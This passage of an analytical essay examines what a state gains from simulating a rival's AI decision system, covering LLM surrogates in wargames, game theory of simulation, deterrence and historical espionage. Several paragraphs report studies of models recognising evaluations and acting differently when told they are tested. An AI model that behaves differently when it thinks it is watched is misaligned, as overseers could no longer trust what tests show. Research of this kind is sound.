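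Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to the habits of language models, and suggests adding a profile of the leader's temperament. That might help, but the surrogate would then be only as accurate as the profile. The experts could judge only whether the AI's behavior was plausible, because there was no real Russian decision to compare it with. A surrogate that reacts more cautiously than the real government would is especially dangerous for a state planning a blockade, because it makes the blockade look safer than it is.

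Studies of AI stand-ins for ordinary people have found a similar pattern. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), the models reproduced which factors changed people's responses and in which direction, but often got the size of the change wrong. A surrogate might therefore correctly rank warships as more provocative than coast guard cutters, but be wrong about whether sending cutters is safe.

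### When a model can tell a test from a real event

A model may also behave differently in a rehearsal because the rehearsal looks like a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest one tested scored highest.

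Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test, but a model that recognizes one may not behave differently. The evidence on behavior is mixed. *HarvestBench* (2026) used a farming game in which AI agents could run over animals. Claude Sonnet 5 killed 19% of the animals under the normal briefing and 10% when told that this was an evaluation, while Haiku 4.5 showed no significant change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Touchent, however, had to present the nuclear decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch.

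A needs the rehearsal and the real crisis to look alike to the model, and they may. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that models could reasonably suspect a test whenever a task has very high stakes, because few people use them for such tasks yet. A real blockade might also look like an exercise to B's model, and the copy could then still predict that model's response well.

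A can also use the weights to reduce the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A could try the same with a stolen copy, but not with a system it can only send questions to.

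### What a copy predicts well and badly

A copy is most useful for predicting averages. Jensen and colleagues' models were inconsistent from run to run but showed clear tendencies over thousands of answers. They chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some tendencies also hold across models. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), moving to a world with several competing powers made war more common for all four models tested, although the increase ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5 to 30 for Sonnet. A surrogate might predict the direction of such an effect, but A would need the real model to measure its size.

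A could also use the copy to find thresholds. It could describe blockades with one to twenty warships, run each version several hundred times, and look for the number of warships at which the share of runs recommending force jumps from, say, 10% to 80%. It would then have to check that the threshold holds under other plausible rules of engagement, deadlines and goals.

A should find the threshold by running these cases rather than by asking the model what it is. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that what a model says about its own behavior, given only a description of the situation, has almost no correlation with what it does (0.04, where 1 is a perfect match). Predicting a model from its actual decisions may become easier as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that more capable models were more coherent across settings, so observers needed less information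 about each setting to predict them.

A copy is much worse at predicting a specific move on a given day. For that, A needs to know what reports B's model will read that morning, its current version and instructions, the result of any random draw (including any randomness that B adds on purpose), and the mood of the commander who reads its advice. If the copy shows that B's model recommends force one time in ten against a blockade by cutters, A still won't know whether B will resist the blockade that A is about to start.

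## What does game theory say when only one side can simulate?

In the blockade arithmetic, B's chance of resisting was fixed at 30% in one case and 10% in the other. But B chooses its decision system, and it may choose a different one if it expects A to run a copy. Game theory analyzes how often A simulates and which system B builds together, because each choice depends on what the other side is likely to do.

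### Paying to see the other side's move

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) provides the closest model of this situation. It starts with an ordinary game in which two players choose at the same time, and gives one of them, the simulator, an extra action. This action reduces the simulator's payoff by *c*, but lets it learn exactly what the other player is about to do, including the result of any random draw, and then play a best response. The simulated player either doesn't find out that this has happened or can't react to it.

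In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble invest it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. If Alice walks away, neither gains anything. Alice profits on average from trusting Bobble only if the chance of betrayal is below 20%, and Bobble earns six times as much by betraying her as by cooperating, so without simulation she walks away.

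Now suppose that Bobble shares part of the AI's code, and that for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run it in isolation and see what it will do. Her payoff comes first in each cell, in thousands of dollars:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate. But then Alice could save $7,000 by trusting Bobble blindly, and Bobble would start betraying her again. The only equilibrium in which she simulates is therefore one where both sides randomize. Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 whenever Bobble would have betrayed her, so she is indifferent between simulating and trusting when the chance of betrayal is 7%. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. By betraying, it gets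 $150,000 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so it is indifferent when she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five.

Her expected gain is 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, or $16,250, and Bobble's is $25,000. Without simulation, both would have got nothing. Bobble betrays her successfully only about 1.2% of the time, since a betrayal succeeds only when she doesn't check.

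The old outcome is still possible, though. If Alice expects Bobble to betray her more than 72% of the time, even the $7,000 check isn't worth buying, because it would so rarely lead to a deal. She walks away without checking, so Bobble has no reason to behave better. Two states could get stuck in the same way if A were so sure of B's hostility that it never tested the copy.

If the price of simulating fell from $7,000 to $1,000, Alice would simulate just as often. Bobble still weighs 150 against 25, so she still has to check five times in six to keep it indifferent. But the rate of betrayal falls from 7% to 1%, and Alice's expected gain rises to $23,750. Kovařík and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. As the cost changes, the simulator's strategy stays the same and the simulated player's strategy changes in proportion, except at a finite number of costs where one kind of equilibrium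 gives way to another. In Alice's game this happens at $20,000, above which she never simulates. So if running copies of a rival's AI became much cheaper, the rival might build its system differently while the amount of simulation stayed the same.

### Games in which simulation helps, and games in which it hurts

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a game in which two players each pick a number from 1 to N. The simulated player loses 1 if the numbers match and wins 1 if they don't. The convoy game is also zero-sum, because the convoy loses every sailing that the fleet intercepts.

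In zero-sum games, simulation provably never helps the simulated player, however large the simulation cost. The simulator can always choose not to simulate and play as it would have before, so it can't end up worse off, and in a zero-sum game the other side gains only if the simulator loses. The result applies to the parts of war that are zero-sum, such as hiding and finding ships. It doesn't cover a crisis as a whole, because both sides lose if the crisis turns into a war.

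In Alice's game, by contrast, both players could gain, and only mistrust prevents it. Kovařík and colleagues call a game a *generalized trust game* if letting the simulated player commit to an action before the other responds would always leave both players strictly better off than in any Nash equilibrium. In every such game (apart from some with ties in the payoffs), if simulation takes few enough resources, it creates an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than any equilibrium without it. For example, suppose A would pull its missiles back from the coast if it knew that B would do the same and not exploit the gap. If B's system would in fact reciprocate, simulating a copy of it could give A the confidence to go first.

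But simulation can also destroy cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues describe two people who could start a company together and earn 100 each. The first would then put the profit in an account with a four-letter password. The second could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities, and a wrong guess means prison (a payoff of −999). So without simulation, they start the company and the second doesn't guess. If the second can simulate the first's choice of password, stealing the profit gives the second 200 and leaves the first with −10. The first foresees this and refuses to start the company, so neither earns the 100.

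States also depend on secrets when they cooperate. Two rivals might want to link their missile-warning centers to avoid false alarms, with each side's system generating the keys that protect its own end of the link. If A could predict B's keys, B would probably refuse the link, which A would rather have than the keys.

Stranger still, simulation can hurt the player who does it. Kovařík and colleagues give payoffs for a *commitment game* without a story, but they fit a dispute over how many troops B keeps on the island. A's payoff comes first:

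| | B keeps a light garrison | B keeps a heavy garrison |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A presses its claim | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A gains a little from holding back against a heavy garrison because B's troops are then tied down. Without simulation, B keeps a light garrison, which is better for B whatever A does. A knows this and presses its claim, so A gets 2 and B gets 1. Now suppose that A always simulates B's decision first. A will press if B chooses a light garrison, giving B 1, and hold back if B chooses a heavy one, giving B 2. B therefore chooses a heavy garrison, and A's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

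A can't avoid the loss just by deciding not to look. If B believes that A will look, B has already placed the heavy garrison, and A does best to respond to it. When simulation is free, the game has both the old equilibrium and this one, which is worse for A. When A receives a benefit for simulating, only the worse one is left. If simulating reduces A's payoff by a moderate amount, an equilibrium much like the worse one remains, in which A simulates half the time and gets slightly less than 1.

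There is no simple rule for telling which kind of game two rivals are in. Kovařík and colleagues proved that deciding whether simulation can help both players is computationally hard in general (co-NP-hard). When simulation takes few resources and the payoffs have no special patterns such as ties, the equilibria are easy to compute. But a state would still need to know the payoffs, including how much its rival values the island.

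### A crisis as a game of Chicken

Game theorists often describe a crisis as a game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose A has begun its blockade and each side can stand firm or yield. If both yield, each gets 0. If only one stands firm, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both stand firm, they fight, and each gets −10.

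Without simulation, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one side stands firm and the other yields. In the third, both choose at random. If B stands firm with probability *p*, A gets −*p* by yielding and (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*, by standing firm. A will randomize only if these are equal, which happens when *p* is 0.1. So in the third equilibrium each side stands firm 10% of the time, they collide 1% of the time, and each gets −0.1 on average.

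Now suppose A always simulates B before acting. If A sees that B will stand firm, it yields, because −1 is better than −10. If A sees that B will yield, it stands firm. B therefore gets 1 by standing firm and −1 by yielding, so it builds a system that stands firm. The two never collide because A yields every time.

War is now less likely, but A gets −1, which is no better than its payoff in any of the three original equilibria. Kovařík and colleagues say that simulation in games like this can be bad, neutral or good for the simulator, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached, but with the payoffs above it can only be bad or neutral.

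This result assumes that B expects A to simulate it and chose its system accordingly. Suppose instead that B didn't expect to be simulated and built a system that stands firm in 10% of crises. A would stand firm in the 90% where B yields and yield in the rest, averaging 0.8 to B's −0.8. There would still be no collisions, so a perfect copy prevents war whether or not B expects it, but A wins unless B has prepared for it.

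The result also depends on A simulating every time. If simulating has any cost, A may instead stand firm without simulating. If B expects that, B yields, and A has no reason to simulate. This is the original equilibrium that favored A, and it survives at any cost of zero or more. A third equilibrium appears if the cost is below 0.9. In it, A simulates 9 times in 11 and otherwise stands firm without simulating, and B nearly always yields. At a cost of 0.09, B stands firm 1% of the time and the two collide in about 0.2% of crises. At a cost of 0.8, they collide in about 1.6% of crises, more often than in the random equilibrium without simulation.

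Whether B can use the copy to force A to back down therefore depends on whether A can credibly refuse to look at the result. That would be difficult if A's staff routinely ran the copy and put its output in every briefing. It would be easier if A didn't have a copy, or if its leaders had publicly tied their careers to the blockade.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always best-responds to what it sees, and they acknowledge that this limits their results. A government might see that B will stand firm and still refuse to yield, out of anger or to gain a reputation for toughness in later crises. B's firm system would then lead to the war it was meant to prevent. Kovařík and colleagues also assume that A will face the same system it simulated, though they point out that the simulated side could supply fake code or change the real code after sharing it.

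### When the copy reveals only probabilities

With stolen weights, A can usually learn only how often B's model recommends force. Security games, in which a defender assigns patrols at random, are an older parallel. Conitzer (2016) explained in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that an attacker can learn the probabilities by watching the defender repeatedly before acting. The attacker may then know that a gate is guarded 60% of the time, but not whether it will be guarded tonight.

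The defender isn't harmed if the attacker is certain to learn the probabilities. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that a player who commits to a mixed strategy in full view of the other does at least as well as in the equilibria of the game without commitment. For example, a fair coin protects the convoy as long as the fleet can't see how it lands. In Chicken, by contrast, the two kinds of simulation lead to the same result if A always simulates, because B's best strategy is to stand firm every time and A can predict that from the probabilities alone.

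Trust is more fragile. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the trust game in which Alice lends $100,000 to Bob, who sends a robot to act for him. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it betrays Alice, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the probability that the robot will cooperate, but not what it will do this time.

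Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would see the 1% risk and trust it anyway. The same reasoning applies at 98% and 97%, and it stops only when trusting the robot is worth nothing to her. That happens at 83.3% cooperation, where 20 × (chance of cooperation) = 100 × (chance of betrayal). Bob has no reason to stop at 85%, where Alice still recovers the 2 she paid, because she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust the robot, so it doesn't affect her decision.

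At 83.3%, Bob would earn 33.3 on average and Alice would earn zero minus the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate. Bob then has no reason to send a robot that cooperates at all, so Alice walks away. Both players lose the benefit they got when Alice could see the robot's exact action.

Partial trust can bring it back. Suppose Alice can also choose a safer arrangement, in which each side gains 10 if the robot cooperates, but she loses only 25 and Bob gains 25 if it betrays her. The robot can't tell which arrangement she has chosen. If Bob lowers the rate of cooperation too far, Alice will still deal with him, but on the safer terms, which are worse for him. The two arrangements are equally good for her when 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 25(1 − *p*), where *p* is the robot's chance of cooperating. That gives *p* = 75/85, or 88.2%, and below that rate she switches to the safer terms.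 Bob therefore keeps the rate at 88.2%, where full trust is worth about 5.9 to Alice, which is more than the simulation costs.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but sometimes sends one that always betrays, and Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise chooses the safer arrangement blindly. When simulating costs 2, he sends the treacherous robot 8% of the time and she simulates about 31% of the time. On average she gains about 3.4 and he gains about 17.2, and both do better than if she had walked away. As with Bobble, betrayal becomes less frequent as the cost of simulation falls.

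Kovařík and colleagues also proved that if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, learning the probabilities can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players. The simulated player can tailor its behavior to each possible move and leave the simulator with only the minimum it could have guaranteed itself anyway. The mutual benefit in the robot example therefore depends on the robot being unable to distinguish full trust from partial trust. This makes the example hard to apply to crises, because when A withdraws missiles from its coast, B's satellites can usually count the ones that are left. Partial trust would help only if A could hide how much it was holding back, for example by secretly keeping some of the withdrawn launchers ready to return.

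Learning only probabilities helps cooperation in one way, by protecting passwords. If B draws its keys at random and A learns only that every key is equally likely, A can't steal anything, and the two can still link their warning centers. Kovařík and colleagues used this idea to construct games in which both players gain if the simulator sees probabilities but not if it sees exact actions, so a more revealing copy can leave both players worse off.

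Probabilities can also be enough when the players need to coordinate as well as trust each other. For example, two armies might have to agree on one of several ceasefire lines, prefer different lines, and then each worry that the other will cross. Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation can improve the outcome for both sides in such cases if a breakdown of trust after they agree is bad enough for the simulated side.

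### When the copy is sometimes wrong

Both models assume that the simulation is accurate, whether it reveals an action or a probability. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that if one player commits to an action and the other sees it with even a tiny chance of error, the first player can lose the entire advantage of moving first.

The garrison dispute shows why. Suppose A's copy is 99% accurate, and A is certain that B keeps a heavy garrison. If the copy predicts a light one, A concludes that the prediction is wrong and holds back as usual. But if A would hold back whatever the copy predicts, B can bring most of its troops home and get 3 instead of 2, so A should stop being certain. The only equilibrium without randomness is the original one, in which B keeps a light garrison and A presses its claim. The same reasoning applies at 99.9% accuracy.

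van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on excluding mixed strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, as long as the error is small. In Bagwell's own example, with a signal that is 99% accurate, the leader keeps the commitment 99% of the time. A report that the leader has broken it is then equally likely to be true or false, and the other player disbelieves it about half the time. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that this equilibrium exists as long as the signal is at least 75% accurate. That threshold depends only on the leader's payoffs. Since B's payoffs in the garrison game are the same as Bagwell's leader's, minus a constant, it applies there too.

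Theory allows both outcomes, but experiments can show which one people reach. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students at Humboldt University play a similar game for money, with 20 pairs at each level of accuracy. In one group, followers saw the leader's decision. In the other two, they received it in a sealed envelope and had to choose before opening it, using a label that was right 99% or 90% of the time. At 99% accuracy, 13 of the 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. At 90%, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session 9 of 11 leaders committed by the end. Commitment therefore kept its value among players with some practice. However, leaders in real crises rarely get ten rounds to learn, and first-round play at 90% accuracy was much closer to Bagwell's prediction.

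Huck and Müller explain this by saying that followers mostly treated the label as true and responded to it. The worst outcome there was losing a few Deutsche marks, but in Chicken the same trust could be disastrous. Suppose B has built a system that always stands firm, and A fully trusts the prediction of a 95% accurate copy. In 5% of crises the copy wrongly predicts that B will yield, so A stands firm and they collide. This is five times the collision rate in the random equilibrium without a copy. B would still get 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.45 on average, so the extra wars wouldn't give it a reason to build a softer system. With these payoffs, a copy that A trusts completely makes war less likely than in that equilibrium only if it is more than 99% accurate.

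A more careful A would notice that B has a strong incentive to stand firm, and would yield even when the copy predicts that B will yield. But an error in the copy also gives A a reason to ignore it. If B believes that A will stand firm whatever the copy predicts, B does best to yield. So a small error is enough to restore the equilibrium that favors A, which reliable and routine simulation had removed.

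The cost of observing the leader can undermine commitment in the same way as error. *The Fragility of Commitment* showed that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the leader's action, the players get the same payoffs as if the action were unobservable. A follower who is sure of what the leader has done won't pay to confirm it, so the leader can do something else undetected. The value of commitment returns if the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that it can also survive among rational players. In that model, the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy, and a mixed-strategy equilibrium fully preserves the value of commitment.

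### Paying for noisy intelligence

Real intelligence has a price and is sometimes wrong. In Solan and Yariv's *Games with espionage* (2004), both players decide in advance how they will respond to events, and one can buy imperfect information about the other's plan. A surrogate of B's decision system would give A similar information.

For games with two actions on each side, they found that the price determines whether the spy buys information but not how much. The price of espionage is therefore a poor guide to its role, as it was when Alice checked Bobble equally often at $7,000 and $1,000. They also found that the spy acts on the information as if it were certain, even though it is only probably correct. This is rational because, with only two actions, a report is worth buying only if it will change what the spy does, so a spy who planned to ignore unwelcome reports wouldn't pay for them.

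Solan and Yariv also examined the chain-store game, in which a store threatens a price war against any new competitor. Once a competitor has entered, a price war would hurt the store more than sharing the market, so the threat isn't credible unless the store has fixed its policy beforehand. They found that the competitor spies only if the store could gain by fixing its policy where its rival could see it. An earlier version, *Games with Espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 1998), reports that when spying is cheap enough, some stores fight and others accommodate. The mixture makes sense, because a competitor who knew that all stores behaved alike would have no reason to spy. Similarly, if copies are cheap, some states might build systems that really would carry out their threats while others don't, and their rivals might pay to tell them apart.

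Whether the spy benefits depends partly on whether the other side knows how accurate the intelligence is. *Entry and espionage with noisy signals* (2014) analyzed a competitor that spies on an established firm before deciding whether to enter its market. If both firms know how accurate the spying is, the established firm benefits from it, and benefits more as accuracy rises. Fairly accurate intelligence then leaves the spy worse off because, as in the garrison dispute, the watched side acts to influence the side watching it. If only the spy knows how accurate the intelligence is, better intelligence helps the spy.

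## When does being predictable strengthen a deterrent?

A threat deters a rival only if the rival believes it. B may intend to fight for the island, but if A thinks B is bluffing, that intention won't stop A from attacking. A copy of B's decision system lets A check the threat before acting, which is the main argument that simulation makes war less likely.

Suppose an attack is worth 10 to A if B doesn't retaliate and −100 if B does. If A expects retaliation with probability *p*, the attack is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, so A expects to gain only if *p* is below about 9.1%. B has built either a firm system, which retaliates 95% of the time, or a soft one, which retaliates 5% of the time. On average, A gets −94.5 from attacking the firm system and 4.5 from attacking the soft one.

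Without a copy, A has to guess which system B has. If A gives the firm system a 2% chance, it expects retaliation with probability 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.8%, and attacks. If A gives the firm system a 50% chance, it expects retaliation half the time and holds back. A changes its mind at 1 chance in 22, or about 4.5%. Now suppose A gets a copy that reveals how often B's system retaliates:

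| B's system | Chance A gives to "firm" | A without a copy | A with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 2% | attacks | holds back |
| Firm | 50% | holds back | holds back |
| Soft | 2% | attacks | attacks |
| Soft | 50% | holds back | attacks |

A copy of B's decision system prevents an attack when A would otherwise have doubted a real threat, and leads to one when A would otherwise have believed a bluff. The prevented attack would have led to retaliation 95% of the time, compared with only 5% for the attack that follows an exposed bluff. A copy would therefore have to expose 19 believed bluffs to cause as many retaliations as it prevents by confirming one doubted threat. This is a strong argument for copies if retaliation means nuclear war. But B still suffers the attack when it doesn't retaliate, so counting only retaliations understates the harm.

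The copy's effect also depends on how often A doubts a real threat. Suppose A's estimates are right on average. Among rivals that A thinks have a 2% chance of being firm, the copy reduces the rate of retaliation from 6.8% to 4.9%, because A no longer attacks the firm ones. Among rivals that A thinks have a 50% chance, the copy raises the rate from zero to 2.5%, because A now attacks the soft half. The copy therefore prevents many wars only if states often underestimate each other's resolve.

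A list of wars blamed on misjudgment is a biased sample of attempts at deterrence. People commonly say that Japan misjudged America's willingness to fight a long war in 1941, that North Korea misjudged America's willingness to defend the South in 1950, and that America then misjudged China's willingness to defend the North. But when a rival believes a bluff, there is no war for historians to explain, so nobody knows how many bluffs have kept the peace.

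### Threats that leave something to chance

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that commitment can make a threat believable, as when troops burn the bridge behind them. An automatic system for retaliation would be an extreme case. According to the Modern War Institute, some American analysts want the United States to build an AI-enabled "dead hand", partly to make its nuclear threats more credible. A rival might doubt that such a system would fire. Running a copy of it could remove some of that doubt, but wouldn't show whether an officer could switch the real system off.

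Schelling also described "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state that would never choose to start a nuclear war can still take steps that might lead to one, and that risk can deter an opponent. In the example above, a 20% chance of retaliation is enough, because the attack would then be worth −12 to A. The threat still works if A learns only that probability from the copy, but not if A also learns the result of each random draw, because A can then attack in the 80% of crises in which B won't retaliate.

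Some of the risk of retaliation comes from outside the copied system. A local commander might fire back without permission, for example, or a submarine crew might misread an order. Suppose the copy shows that B's system is soft, with a 5% chance of retaliation, but A thinks there is a separate 5% chance of retaliation from outside the system. The combined risk is 9.75%, just over the 9.1% that A will accept, so A still holds back, though the system's 5% alone would not have deterred it.

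Uncertainty can therefore protect a state as well as endanger it. The Modern War Institute argues that AI-aided deception could leave nuclear powers permanently unsure of the balance between their forces. They might respond by building more weapons and spying more aggressively, but they might also be less tempted to strike first.

### What states can't credibly tell each other

War is expensive for both sides, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to find it. In one of his examples, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If they agree that each has an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. If each is certain that it would win, each expects $80, and no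 split can give both that much.

Rational states with the same information should agree about their chances in a war. Fearon concludes that when rational states disagree, at least one must have private information, such as a secret weapon or a better idea of what an ally will do. Private information about resolve can cause a war even when the two sides agree about their military strength. If A doesn't know how much B will tolerate, A may do best to take something valuable and accept some risk that B will fight.

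B has a reason to exaggerate when it tells A what it would fight for, because it wants a good deal as well as peace. If A took less whenever B sounded tough, B would sound tough whether or not it meant to fight, and A would learn nothing from what B said. States also have reasons to hide their strengths, for example to keep a rival from preparing defenses against a surprise attack.

Fearon illustrates the problem with the weeks before the First World War. On July 21, 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia meant the warning, but it would have had reason to give the same warning even if it had planned to back down.

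States can make their threats more believable by mobilizing troops, signing alliances or staking their leaders' reputations at home. These signals are informative because a state that didn't mean to fight would be less willing to send them, often because they create a real risk of war. An attempt to prevent a miscalculation can therefore start the fighting.

A copy of B's decision system could avoid this problem. A would learn about B's resolve from what the copy does in a rehearsal, without B having to mobilize anyone. If German leaders could have reliably rehearsed Russia's response in July 1914, they would have had much less reason to dismiss the warning as bluster. This is the best theoretical argument that copies would make war less likely.

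But B may have to give up a lot for peace. In Fearon's model, when neither side has private information, A takes the most that B would give up without fighting, and B lets it. If the two sides have even odds in the $100 dispute, A takes $70. When A is unsure of B's limit, A may take less in order to reduce the risk of war. A copy of B's decision system could therefore prevent a war and still leave B with less than it would have had if A had been unsure.

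A copy of B's decision system also gives A only some of the private information that can cause a war. A may learn when B would fight but not whether B's torpedoes work. B, meanwhile, learns nothing about A from the copy. If B wrongly believes that A would abandon a blockade at the first shot, B may fire that shot no matter how well A understands B. A might foresee this from the copy but would still have to convince B that the blockade is serious, which is the problem Germany and Russia had.

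### Promises that a copy can't guarantee

Fearon's other main cause of war is the *commitment problem*. Two states may both prefer a settlement to war, but one will later have a reason to break the settlement, and nobody can force that state to comply. Fearon argues that this can explain preventive wars, preemptive wars and some wars over strategically valuable territory.

Suppose B is growing stronger and will be able to close an important strait in five years. B promises never to close it. A runs a copy of B's decision system a thousand times, and the copy never recommends closing the strait. This is good evidence that B is sincere today. But in five years B will have a stronger navy and probably different leaders and a different decision system, and it will gain more from closing the strait than from keeping its promise.

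A could also use the copy to predict what B would do with a stronger navy. If the copy still recommends leaving the strait open, A is only slightly reassured, because B can replace the system. If it recommends closing the strait, A has a new reason to attack while B is weak, so in this case a more accurate prediction makes war more likely.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's causes to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of preemptive war before one state builds it. A copy of the leading state's present system wouldn't help much, because rivals would fear what that state might do with a system that doesn't exist yet.

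### Wargames with an unknown AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has tested how people respond when they don't know how much a rival relies on AI. Its *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises from early 2023 with 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. Green and Purple could both retaliate after a first strike.

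CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same briefing on the crisis and the military balance, except that one also had an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and the other did not know what they were. Purple followed a script in which it escalated regardless of what the players did. In the first round there was a crisis but no fighting. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base. In the third, it launched conventional strikes across the region, hitting some of Green's early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases.

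In the first round, the two groups chose similar mixes of diplomatic, economic, military and information measures, with no significant difference in severity. The players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of signal ten times, compared with four for the uninformed players, because they expected the AI to notice weak signals. The uninformed players preferred medium-strength moves that would test Purple's abilities and resolve. They also used more diplomacy, and said the crisis would be more stable if each side understood the other's AI. The groups didn't differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

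The two groups differed significantly only in the third round, in how they responded to the large conventional attack. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, hoping to leave both Purple's leaders and its algorithms a way to de-escalate. Those who didn't know chose harsher but still non-nuclear strikes, to compensate for their ignorance with a show of force. This supports the idea that ignorance of a rival's AI is dangerous, at least once fighting has begun.

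But the evidence is weak. CSIS reported six main comparisons and found a significant difference in one. If the tests were independent and used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The players also talked with others in their room, so their choices weren't fully independent. CSIS called for more participants, more non-American players and tests of more levels of AI capability.

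The games provide even less evidence about copies of a decision system. The informed players had an estimate of how much AI Purple used, but they couldn't query Purple's system to see what it would do. And since Purple escalated regardless, we can't tell from the games whether the milder response would have ended the war sooner.

Their knowledge also led the informed players to discuss slowing the crisis with an attack that would confuse the AI advising Purple's leaders. They meant to avoid escalation, but Purple might have taken interference with its command system as preparation for a larger strike.

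### Topaz and Able Archer

A threat of retaliation also depends on reassurance. If A thinks B will attack anyway, it has less to lose by attacking first. Suppose being struck first is worth −120 to A. Attacking B's firm system is worth −94.5, so A does better to attack if it thinks the chance that B will strike is above about 79%. A copy that showed B's system never striking first could prevent that war, provided A believed what it saw.

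The closest historical parallel is Rainer Rupp, code-named Topaz, who spied for the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, while working at NATO headquarters in Brussels. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Gets 12-Year Term in Germany* (1994) reported his conviction for treason. He testified that for more than a decade he had taken sensitive papers home, photographed them and delivered them to the Stasi, which passed them on.

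In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In the popular version, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, helped to calm them by reporting that NATO wasn't preparing for war. If that is right, insight into a rival's decision-making helped to prevent a nuclear war.

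The archives support parts of this story. The Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* (2003) describes Stasi files showing that Stasi agents obtained NATO's war plans, including the 1981 plan of an American army corps in Germany. The Stasi recognized in its preface to that plan that NATO's concept was defensive. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020) describes an East German military overview that set out the scenario in detail before the exercise. The overview explained the planned escalation to nuclear war as "a function of the exercise's objectives", not as NATO's view of the real international situation.

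The evidence for Rupp's own report is weaker. Miles quotes Rupp as having found "no indication that NATO was preparing for war", but cites a later article and the memoirs of the East German spymaster Markus Wolf, not a file from 1983. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer write in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that East Germany's foreign intelligence service destroyed most of its files just before German unification. Rupp's message may have been among them, but without it historians can't tell exactly what he reported, who read it or whether it changed anyone's mind.

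Rupp later made the danger sound much greater. In a 2015 interview he said the Soviets had been "completely convinced" that Able Archer was cover for a real nuclear strike. In describing a book that Rupp wrote with two former East German intelligence officers, the publisher Eulenspiegel similarly claims that a third world war was within reach that autumn. Rupp has an obvious interest in this version, since his spying looks more like a service to peace if the world was close to war.

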